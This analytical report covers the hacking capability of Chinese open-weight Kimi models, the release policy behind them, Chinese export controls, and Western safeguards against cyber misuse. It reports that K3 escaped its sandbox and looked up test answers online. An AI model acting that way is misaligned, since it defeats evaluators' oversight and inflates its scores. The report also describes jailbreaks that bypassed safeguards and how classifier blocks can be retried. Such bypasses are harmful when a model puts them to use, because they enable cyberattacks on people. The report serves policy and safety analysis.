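ExploitBench gives partial credit. It grades 16 capabilities, according to TechInformed, from reaching the vulnerable code to executing arbitrary code. In between, the model has to reproduce the crash, read and change the program's memory at will, and control which instructions run next. A model can therefore score 50% without completing half the exploits.

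Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks before K3, scored 24%. K3 earned all of its points at milestones before arbitrary code execution, which it did not achieve on any of the 41 tasks. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20. Although the test is small, chance cannot explain a gap that wide, because the 95% Wilson interval for zero successes in 41 tasks has an upper limit of about 9%.

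UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. In July, anyone could therefore use all of K3's ability but only part of the US models' ability, so the practical gap for an attacker was smaller than the gap in scores.

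The institutes also placed K3 on a common scale of cyber ability. They used an approach inspired by item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and test-taker ability together. On this scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time. K3's position on the scale is less certain than other models' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

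### A simulated attack on a company

The institutes tested whether K3 could carry an attack through a whole organisation. They used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
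|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |

K3's one complete attack raises its average. In the other nine attempts it reached about step 15, just under halfway. The steps also take different amounts of work, so the averages are only a rough guide to how much of the attack a model can manage.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 2% and 40%. If the true rate is 10%, someone who ran the attack ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A failed attempt in the simulation only uses computing time, but on a real network it could alert the defenders, who might then lock the intruder out.

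"The Last Ones" has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also made sure that it can be completed. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly protected company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The result doesn't show that K3 could do the same to a well-defended company.

Irregular tested a copy of K3 on its own machines and also found it a capable but unreliable attacker. K3 was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve a task on CyScenarioBench, its test of multi-stage attacks. K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, which involves open-ended research on real targets. Irregular thought K3 trailed the best closed models more in keeping a long operation on track and recovering from setbacks than in basic security knowledge.

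If that is right, the extra post-training that Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro strengthened what K3 lacked most.

### K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench

According to Moonshot's model card, the description that accompanies the weights, K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 on ExploitBench. Despite the data removal, this is more than twice K3's score in July and nearly equal to the average of the leading US models at that time.

The score alone doesn't show how many complete exploits K3.1 Pro wrote. If all 16 capabilities counted equally, a model that demonstrated all but the last on every task would score 94% without writing a complete exploit. The leading US models had a similar score in July and completed 20 of 41 exploits, so a similar number is a reasonable guess for K3.1 Pro. A number near zero is very unlikely, because K3.1 Pro succeeded on xdev-bench-hard, where only complete exploits count.

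The 42.5-point gap between K3's 32.2 and the 74.7 could partly reflect differences in harness, reasoning effort, token budget or number of attempts, because government testers produced the lower figure and Moonshot the higher one. Moonshot also knows best which settings suit its model, while the institutes had to test K3 when it was a few days old and they could not yet run it from public weights.

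K3's results depended heavily on the test. It completed no exploits in the institutes' 41 tasks but completed a third of those in Moonshot's xdev-bench-hard. If Moonshot's test has 21 tasks, as its scores suggest, and K3 were equally likely to succeed on a task from either test, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 cases. Moonshot's tasks cover a wider range of software, include a hint and allow three attempts, and any of these could account for the difference.

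To settle the question, a tester would have to run K3 and K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench with identical settings and report complete exploits separately from the overall score.

### Finding and fixing flaws

Artificial Analysis (2026) offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison because it tested both models itself, but its Cyber Index measures something different. The index, launched in September, is designed for security teams that want to find and repair flaws in their own software, and none of its tasks requires a working exploit.

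The index combines three tests:

- CWE-Bench-AA has 120 tasks. The model gets a real open-source project and a description of the area of concern, and has to find the vulnerability and patch it without breaking anything else.
- DeepsecBench-AA compares the flaws that a model finds in application code with a list that experts have verified.
- CyberGym-E2E-AA has 131 tasks, each from a different project written in the programming languages C or C++. The model has to find a memory-safety bug, reproduce it and patch it.

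K3.1 Pro scored 64 on the index, up from 41 for K3, and its score on the CyberGym-E2E-AA component rose from 58% to 95%, Franzen reports. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the closest open-weight rival on Moonshot's exploit test, scored 57 on the index.

If the index is a plain average of its three tests, CyberGym-E2E-AA contributed about 12 of the 23 points, and the other two tests rose by an average of 16 points. The partner companies keep the tasks in those two tests private, so K3.1 Pro probably did not see them in training. CyberGym-E2E comes from academic research, and some of the larger rise on that test could be because the model had already seen the bugs. The rise on the private tests still suggests a substantial improvement.

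The results support Moonshot's claim that the model remains useful to defenders. K3.1 Pro is clearly better than K3 at finding and fixing flaws, though the unfiltered checkpoint might have done even better.

Attackers also have to find flaws, a step that Moonshot's test, xdev-bench-hard, largely skips. K3.1 Pro's 95% suggests that it would often need less help than that test provides. But multiplying 95% by the 81.0% on Moonshot's test would not reliably estimate how often the model could go from unexamined code to a complete exploit, because the tests use different bugs and a flaw that is easy to find may be hard to exploit.

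The rankings can also understate the ability of closed models with strict safeguards. When safeguards stop a model from doing a task, Artificial Analysis counts the result as a safety block, separately from successes.

K3.1 Pro's other results fit Moonshot's explanation that hacking skill grew with general skill. The model improved most at carrying out long tasks with tools. Franzen reports that Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of coding agents. Scores rose much less on tests that depend more on knowledge and reasoning, from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, and from 59% to 61% on the scientific programming test SciCode.

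### Which scores can be compared

| Test | Tester | What it measures | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | AISI and CAISI | progress towards an exploit | 32.2% | no result |
| ExploitBench | Moonshot | progress towards an exploit | no result | 74.7% |
| xdev-bench-hard | Moonshot | complete exploits | 33.3% | 81.0% |
| Cyber Index | Artificial Analysis | finding and fixing flaws | 41 | 64 |
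| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Artificial Analysis | finding, reproducing and fixing memory bugs | 58% | 95% |
| The Last Ones | AISI and CAISI | steps in a network attack | 17 of 32 | no result |

The two models can be compared directly only in the three rows that have results for both, and K3.1 Pro did much better in all three. The size of each improvement means little outside that test, because a 20-point gain can be easy on one set of tasks and very hard on another. A higher score on xdev-bench-hard than on the Cyber Index also doesn't mean that the model is better at attack than at defence.

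In August 2026, K3 escaped its sandbox and looked up a test's answers online, which is another reason to check how testers obtained a score. A score obtained this way overstates the model's skill at the task, though escaping a sandbox takes some of the abilities that cyber tests try to measure. K3's escape is not evidence that K3.1 Pro obtained any of the scores above in the same way.

### Tests since the weights came out

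Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published an assessment of K3.1 Pro by early December 2026. The most important missing result is how often the model can complete a simulated network attack. K3 did so in one in ten attempts, and K3.1 Pro's progress in long tasks gives good reason to expect a higher rate, but no published score measures this directly.

In a newer refusal test by the research organisation FAR.AI, K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

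K3.1 Pro has safeguards besides the data removal. They work against someone who simply asks for harmful help, but they are weak against anyone more determined. The figures measure how often the model gives harmful help, but they don't show whether a difficult attack based on that help would succeed. The exploit tests are better evidence of that.

### How far open models trail closed ones

K3.1 Pro's skills matter more if attackers can't already get the same help elsewhere. One way to assess this is to look at how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, and of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

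AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar result, and counted the months between their release dates. One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. AISI also used longer simulated attacks, including "The Last Ones".

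| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

The estimate applies only to the best open model available at the time. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models for cyber tasks. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used fewer of them. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of those models.

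CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result for the same model. It found that the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. In general ability, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months, so an open model can evidently be closer to the leaders in hacking than in other work.

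A lag measured in months can be misleading when progress is uneven. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that this result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. An open model whose abilities stay the same could be four months behind in June and much further behind by autumn.

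AISI made its estimate before it could test K3's public weights, and no newer estimate for cyber skills seems to be available. K3.1 Pro's ExploitBench score allows a rough guess. The leading US models in the July assessment were available by 23 July, three months before K3.1 Pro's launch. If Moonshot's 74.7 and the institutes' 76.2 were comparable, K3.1 Pro would have nearly matched those models at least three months after they became available. That would suggest open models did follow the spring's jumps, at least in exploit development, but the test conditions differed, so this inference is weak. Newer closed models have appeared since July.

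EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 93 days. This figure refers to the Progress Index, which measures general ability, not hacking specifically. EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a different general index, from Artificial Analysis.

AISI considers the lag important because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a new skill, security teams with access to those models can look for and fix software flaws before the skill becomes available without the safeguards. With a four-month lag, an organisation that installs security updates twice a year could still be running unpatched software when an open model gains the skill.

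Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although each would probably not get as far.

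## Moonshot's rule for what it will release, and the pressures on it

When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, it said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne quotes it. It also argues that cyber capability should spread gradually, and says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, according to Maier.

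### What the rule allows

The "absolute frontier" most naturally means the best cyber ability of any model, open or closed. Constantin describes a narrower aim: not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. The two versions of the rule would have allowed different releases.

| Model | Weaker than the best closed model? | Weaker than the best rival open model? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | yes | no |
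| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered checkpoint | yes | no |
| K3.1 Pro, released model | yes | yes |

The answers for K3 come from the July tests that NIST published, and the others from xdev-bench-hard.

On that test, Moonshot's rule, as worded, did not require it to remove the data. The unfiltered checkpoint still trailed GPT-5.6 Sol, which also meets the three-month condition because it was already available when K3 came out in mid-July.

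Moonshot may have wanted a safety margin, which would be sensible with such a small test. The margin also looks thinner on ExploitBench, where the released model scored 74.7 and the leading US models averaged 76.2 in July. If removing the data lowered this score as much as it lowered the score on Moonshot's test, the unfiltered checkpoint would have scored about 84, which is above the July average but perhaps not above the best of those models.

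Constantin's narrower version fits the data removal better, because the removal took K3.1 Pro from just ahead of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to just behind it. But that version would have ruled out K3, which was ahead of every other open model in July. It also conflicts with the plan to let capability spread gradually, because open models would stop improving if none could be better than the best existing one.

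The rule also doesn't specify whether the frontier includes models that very few people can use. Fortune (2026) reported that only the enterprises in Anthropic's Glasswing programme can use Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 counts, Moonshot could publish weights that are better at hacking than any model the public can use. The three-month comparison avoids this problem because it covers only public models. However, Moonshot offered it as a fact about K3.1 Pro, and it may not be a condition for later releases.

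### The argument for releasing the weights

Moonshot's case depends on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. If an attacker's best current tool has ability b and a new model has ability c, the attacker gains

max(0, c − b).

A model weaker than what attackers already have adds no risk by this measure. Moonshot says stronger closed models have been public for months, so K3.1 Pro should add little risk.

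The release also has to do some good, and Moonshot points to its value to defenders. Maier gives the example of teams that check legacy code, meaning old software still in use but rarely reviewed for security. Closed models don't always suit this work. The most capable one is available only to selected enterprises, and safeguards such as OpenAI's cyber guard can block honest requests. Some organisations also cannot send their source code to another company's servers, but they can run an open-weight model on their own machines.

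The last part of the argument is that the lag behind closed models gives defenders time to prepare. K3.1 Pro trails models that are at least three months old, so its lag should be longer than three months. That would fit AISI's estimate of four to seven months for open models.

The benefit to defenders is real, but neglected software is also where it is hardest to obtain. A program usually goes without security reviews because nobody has the time or money for them, and the same shortage slows repairs. Suppose a model finds 100 flaws in an old program and its maintainers can repair 20 a month. After three months, 40 flaws would remain, and an attacker with a similar model could find many of them. If nobody maintains the program, all 100 would remain. Open weights would help organisations with neglected software more if those organisations also received money or staff for repairs.

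The three-month waiting period also protects only those who use it to check their code with a closed model that is already public. Large software makers are the most likely to benefit, but when Moonshot talks about neglected systems, it does not mean theirs.

### Closed models as the yardstick

Developers of closed models screen requests, so b in the formula should stand for the help attackers can actually get, which may be much less than the model could give.

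GPT-5.6 Sol solved 100% of the tasks on Moonshot's test, and K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker could get usable help from GPT-5.6 Sol on only 20% of similar tasks before OpenAI blocked the requests or closed the account. Moonshot can't shut off anyone's copy of K3.1 Pro. If the attacker had only these two models to choose from, releasing K3.1 Pro would raise the share of tasks they could solve from 20% to 81%, even though it is the weaker model.

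Moonshot could reply that screening is imperfect and that skilled attackers get around it. This is a fair point, and the more often they succeed, the better the comparison with closed models holds. If attackers could get help from closed models on 90% of the tasks, K3.1 Pro would add nothing. How much help they can get probably varies between attackers. A state intelligence service may have several ways to reach a closed model's full ability, or may not need it. A criminal with little experience is more likely to give up after a few refusals, and would gain more from open weights.

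Any limit that depends on the best closed model can also rise but never fall, because a new release can't lower the best result so far. After a jump like those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, Moonshot's rule would allow a much more capable open model, even if defenders had made no progress.

A fixed limit would avoid this. Moonshot could decide, for example, never to publish the weights of a model that completes a simulated attack on a company network in more than a set share of attempts. It would then have to justify any change to the limit by showing that defences had improved.

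Here too, Moonshot can reasonably reply that a fixed limit on one company's models stops protecting anybody once a rival publishes a stronger one, and from then on only loses that company customers. A relative rule is easier to keep, which has some value in a voluntary commitment, but mainly because Moonshot has had to do so little to follow it. The rule would become hard to follow only if Moonshot built the best model in the world at hacking. The company would then have to withhold the weights, weaken the model much further or wait for a closed rival to catch up.

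### DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and the strongest open model

The marginal-risk argument is stronger when K3.1 Pro is compared with other open models, because nobody screens requests to a downloaded copy. An attacker who already had DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored slightly higher on Moonshot's test, would gain nothing on average by switching to K3.1 Pro.

But the same fact also shrinks the benefit of the data removal, because attackers can choose whichever open model scores highest. Without the removal, that would have been the unfiltered checkpoint, at 90.5%. With it, the highest-scoring model is DeepSeek's, at 85.7%. The removal lowered the score of Moonshot's model by 9.5 points, but it lowered the best score available to an attacker by only 4.8 points, or one task if the test has 21.

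If DeepSeek had taken the same step and also lost 9.5 points, V4.1-Flash would have scored about 76%, and K3.1 Pro would have been the strongest open model on the list at 81.0%. The best result available to attackers would have fallen by the full 9.5 points. Each developer's restraint therefore limits attackers more if the others join in. With so few tasks, these figures are only an illustration, but the same reasoning would apply to a larger test.

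An attacker can also use both models. V4.1-Flash apparently failed three of the 21 tasks, and K3.1 Pro may have solved all three or none. If it solved them, the release added to what attackers can do even though K3.1 Pro has the lower score. Moonshot could clear this up by publishing which tasks each model solved.

Which model ranks higher also depends on the test. K3.1 Pro did better than V4.1-Flash on the Cyber Index, so it could be more useful for finding flaws to attack. A model can be better than its rivals at finding flaws but worse at writing exploits, yet Moonshot's rule refers to "cyber capability" as if it were a single quantity.

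Another problem with comparing each release only with what is already available is that small steps add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the best open score by four points, every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little marginal risk, but together they would have raised the score by 40 points. Moonshot would probably answer that this is what gradual spread means, and that defenders improve over the same period. Whether defenders improve fast enough depends on patching and staffing, which comparisons between models don't measure.

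### Whether outsiders can check the comparison

Maier finds the case for open weights serious and openly made, but he objects that outsiders cannot check the key comparison because it uses an internal benchmark and closed models. Moonshot listed only one closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose lead over K3.1 Pro could be chance. K3.1 Pro probably does trail the best closed models, since it trails them on several other benchmarks, but Moonshot's exploit test alone does not establish this.

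Outside testing before a release would make the rule much more convincing. The British and American institutes did this with K3 in July. In the twelve days before anyone could download K3.1 Pro, testers could have run it and older closed models on the same tasks and published the results. Moonshot could also promise to delay releasing the weights if the results contradicted its own. That would require it to name the tests in advance and say how far behind a model must be. Neither AsiaOne nor Maier reports that it has done so.

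### China's draft export controls

A week before the launch, China proposed export controls that mention AI hacking tools by name. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a plan to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, in particular large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

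The plan would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and mutate it so that security software no longer recognises it. The plan would only restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, so exporters would need a licence. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026), quotes a ministry spokesperson's reasons: attackers could use technology such as AI malware generation against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, or to get past national security defences. The spokesperson also said that, in the hands of non-state or malicious groups, it could endanger national security and people everywhere.

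Treating the two technologies differently makes sense, because companies need to find vulnerabilities to repair them and have much less use for new malware. This distinction is harder to apply to a general model like K3.1 Pro, which can find flaws, repair them and write exploits with the same weights. The ministry says most of the listed technologies have specific technical criteria, but the spokesperson did not say whether the ability to perform such tasks makes a general-purpose model a hacking technology.

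Even if K3.1 Pro counted as restricted technology, the draft would create few obstacles to publishing it. 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's answers in full and explains how the controls would apply to different ways of offering AI abroad.

| How a restricted AI technology reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | not covered |
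| Lightweight version on the user's own device | not covered |
| Local deployment abroad | covered |
| Deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad | covered, but automatic licence possible |
| New open-source release | covered, but automatic licence possible |
| Technology that is already open source | not covered |

Export controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Someone abroad who uses an API receives only the model's answers, so the technology stays in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also notes this exception. The ministry hopes to encourage open-source AI, so for new open-source releases it wants a procedure that would let exporters go ahead almost as soon as they apply.

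This order is odd from a security point of view. A company that installs a restricted model for a single known customer abroad could need an ordinary licence, while one that publishes the same model's weights for anyone to download could get its licence automatically. The ministry evidently values the benefits of open source highly. The quick procedure presumably applies only to restricted technology, since a licence for a banned export would defeat the ban. A model that fell under the malware category might therefore not qualify for it.

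The weights of K3.1 Pro have been public since 4 November, so the exception for existing open-source technology may already cover them. This depends on whether the authorities count a model as open source even if its training data are private.

The plan's registration requirement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the listed technologies, and they must do so until a final catalogue comes into force. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must register if they license Chinese technology for use abroad, which could describe publishing weights under a licence that anyone in the world may use. But companies must state the recipient, the destination country and the expected value on the form,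 which suggests that the ministries were thinking of contracts with known customers. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot registered K3.1 Pro.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries could still change the list, the technical criteria and the exceptions before adopting a final catalogue.

The draft is unlikely to have directly caused the data removal. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only a week after the draft appeared, which is too little time to change the training data, retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and test it. However, the ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, so some developers may have known about the plan. The company and the government were worried about the same abilities at the same time, but there is no public evidence that Moonshot was one of those developers or that the plan influenced its decision.

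### Pressure from Washington

Moonshot was also under pressure from the United States. In July, the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reports. The accusations also concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A developer that distils a closed American model can acquire some of its skills without paying for the research behind them.

Removing hacking material does not address either accusation, because both are about how Moonshot built its models, not what people can do with them. The July tests by the British and American institutes are more relevant, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone can change a model with open weights, so more refusal training would have been a weak response. Reducing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is at least an attempt to deal with that problem.

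K3 had also surprised analysts, who had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, according to Fortune. The magazine expected K3's success to directly affect the debate over how to regulate advanced AI. American officials are more likely to ask what attackers can do with Chinese open models as those models become stronger.

In September, Anthropic warned about GLM-5.3, the latest open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has a commercial interest in this debate, but that does not make the warning wrong. GLM-5.3 did far worse on Moonshot's test than K3.1 Pro did even after the data removal, so anyone worried about GLM-5.3's hacking skills has more reason to worry about K3.1 Pro's. In November, the chairs of House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models,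 but by then Moonshot had announced its decision.

Moonshot may have had several motives. It was preparing to list its shares, had been criticized over K3's escape from a sandbox, and faced accusations from a government that could make its business harder. It may also have been alarmed by how quickly the model's hacking skills grew during training. Nothing Moonshot has published shows which of these motives mattered most.

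### Other Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba do not appear to have announced a similar rule or published scores with and without data removal. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 the same month, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October.

They may still have taken precautions. A developer can filter its training data without telling anyone, and V4.1-Flash might have scored higher than 85.7% without some unpublished measure. But an unannounced measure does little to persuade rivals to do the same, and outsiders cannot compare its effect with the effect of Moonshot's measures.

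Developers also have a reason not to publish such a comparison, since they may be criticized if the reduction turns out to be small, as Moonshot was. Governments or large customers could change this by requiring the comparison before they approve or buy a model. Moonshot would then no longer be at a disadvantage for publishing its numbers first.

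## How Western developers limit cyber misuse

The developer of a closed model can leave the model's hacking skill largely intact and control who uses it. Anthropic has described this approach in detail, including where it failed. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company released one model under two names in June 2026. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has strict safeguards, while a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted. Any difference in what the two groups can do therefore comes from the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current versions, which keep this arrangement.

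### Refusal training

Refusal training changes the model itself, so no other system has to run alongside the model. The developer has to retrain the model to change what it refuses.

Refusal rates can vary a lot between versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports a test of the model as an agent without Anthropic's extra production safeguards. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks (those that can serve attack or defence) more often than any other model in the test, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A model that refuses less security work probably also helps more attackers. In a different test, Opus 5.5's predecessor, Opus 5, had cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested.

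Refusals also depend on the information a model has about the user's purpose, which the user can lie about. Users can bypass refusals too, as FAR.AI did with K3.1 Pro. Anthropic therefore treats refusals as one of several safeguards.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks both requests and answers, and can stop the main model from responding. The developer runs it on the same service as the main model. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted security work into four categories and published examples of each.

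| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | blocked |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | blocked for ordinary users |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | many requests allowed, a large fraction blocked |
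| Benign use | debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | allowed, apart from false alarms |

A penetration test is a simulated attack ordered by a system's owner. It involves many of the same steps as a real attack, so a classifier often can't tell from the request whether the user has permission. Anthropic plans to block penetration testing in Fable 5 until it has better ways of giving access only to people it trusts.

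Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and explains that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The effect is similar to setting a stricter threshold in a data filter. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, because a weak jailbreak may only unlock requests that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution.

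Changing a data filter means training the model again, but Anthropic can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model and can set different limits for different models. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said it expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The Opus 5 classifiers let users search source code for vulnerabilities but block exploit generation, penetration testing and searches of binaries, which Anthropic associates more with attackers. The distinction between source code and binaries makes sense because a company usually has the source code of its own software, while an outsider often has only the finished program. Anthropic also began allowing source code searches on Fable 5.1 in September, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

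#### Test results and a bypass

Before launch, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of attack tasks in Anthropic's own tests. The company also offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. An external partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

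These are good results, but a single openly harmful request is probably the easiest kind to catch. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period, so a skilled team with more time might well find one. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

By 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Many weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed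 only routine defensive work. The comparison supports that conclusion, though Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching it.

By the end of the month, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. A long run of blocked requests could also draw attention to the account.

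#### False alarms

The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards, which covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, had triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK calls this a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and reports many more false alarms in tests with legitimate security work. Even standard terms such as "CVE", the label for publicly listed vulnerabilities, often set off the safeguards.

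The 5% figure includes justified interventions, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom don't work in security, so it is little help in predicting what a security team will experience.

Most safeguard interventions probably affect harmless users. If one session in every 1,000 were malicious and the safeguards triggered in 50 of every 1,000, at least 49 of the 50 would be false alarms. Loosening the classifier would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

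Anthropic reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, although Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. OpenAI's cyber guard may also produce false positives, since some of Moonshot's coding tasks triggered it in July.

#### Rating the damage of a jailbreak

Anthropic has also drafted a scale for rating how serious a cyber jailbreak is, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four points:

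- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, it rates CJS-0 regardless of the other three points. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but it would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

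Moonshot uses the same idea of marginal risk to justify publishing weights. Each company's releases can therefore lead the other to loosen its limits. Moonshot allows itself to publish models that are less capable than the best closed ones, so it can release a stronger Kimi once the public Claude improves. Anthropic wants to let its public models find any flaw that other widely available models can find, so it has less reason to block such work when Kimi gets stronger.

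### Handing risky requests to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. A harmless user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, while an attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would give. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch.

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also fall back to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's app, the conversation then stays with the weaker model. Users can switch back, but Anthropic warns that the safeguards may trigger again if the original request is still in the conversation. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and can block the request too. Companies that build on Claude can turn on automatic fallback in their software. If the fallback fails, Anthropic's system returns a refusal with the category "cyber" and the name of a model to try instead.

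OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and sent requests that looked risky to the older GPT-5.2.

A fallback limits an attacker only if the second model is much less useful for the attack. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit demonstration. For tasks at that level, switching to Opus 4.8 does little to limit an attacker, so the protection has to come from Opus 4.8's own safeguards. The fallback is more effective against attacks that require a model as strong as Fable 5. As developers replace old models with better ones, fallback models will become more capable too.

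### Verified access for security professionals

Classifiers cannot determine whether a user has permission to attack a system, so developers also vet users. When Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, Anthropic invited professional vulnerability researchers and penetration testers to join its Cyber Verification Program. Members later received a version of Opus 5 with fewer security restrictions. According to Anthropic, by November organisations could also apply through the programme for access to Mythos 5.2.

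OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for whole teams.

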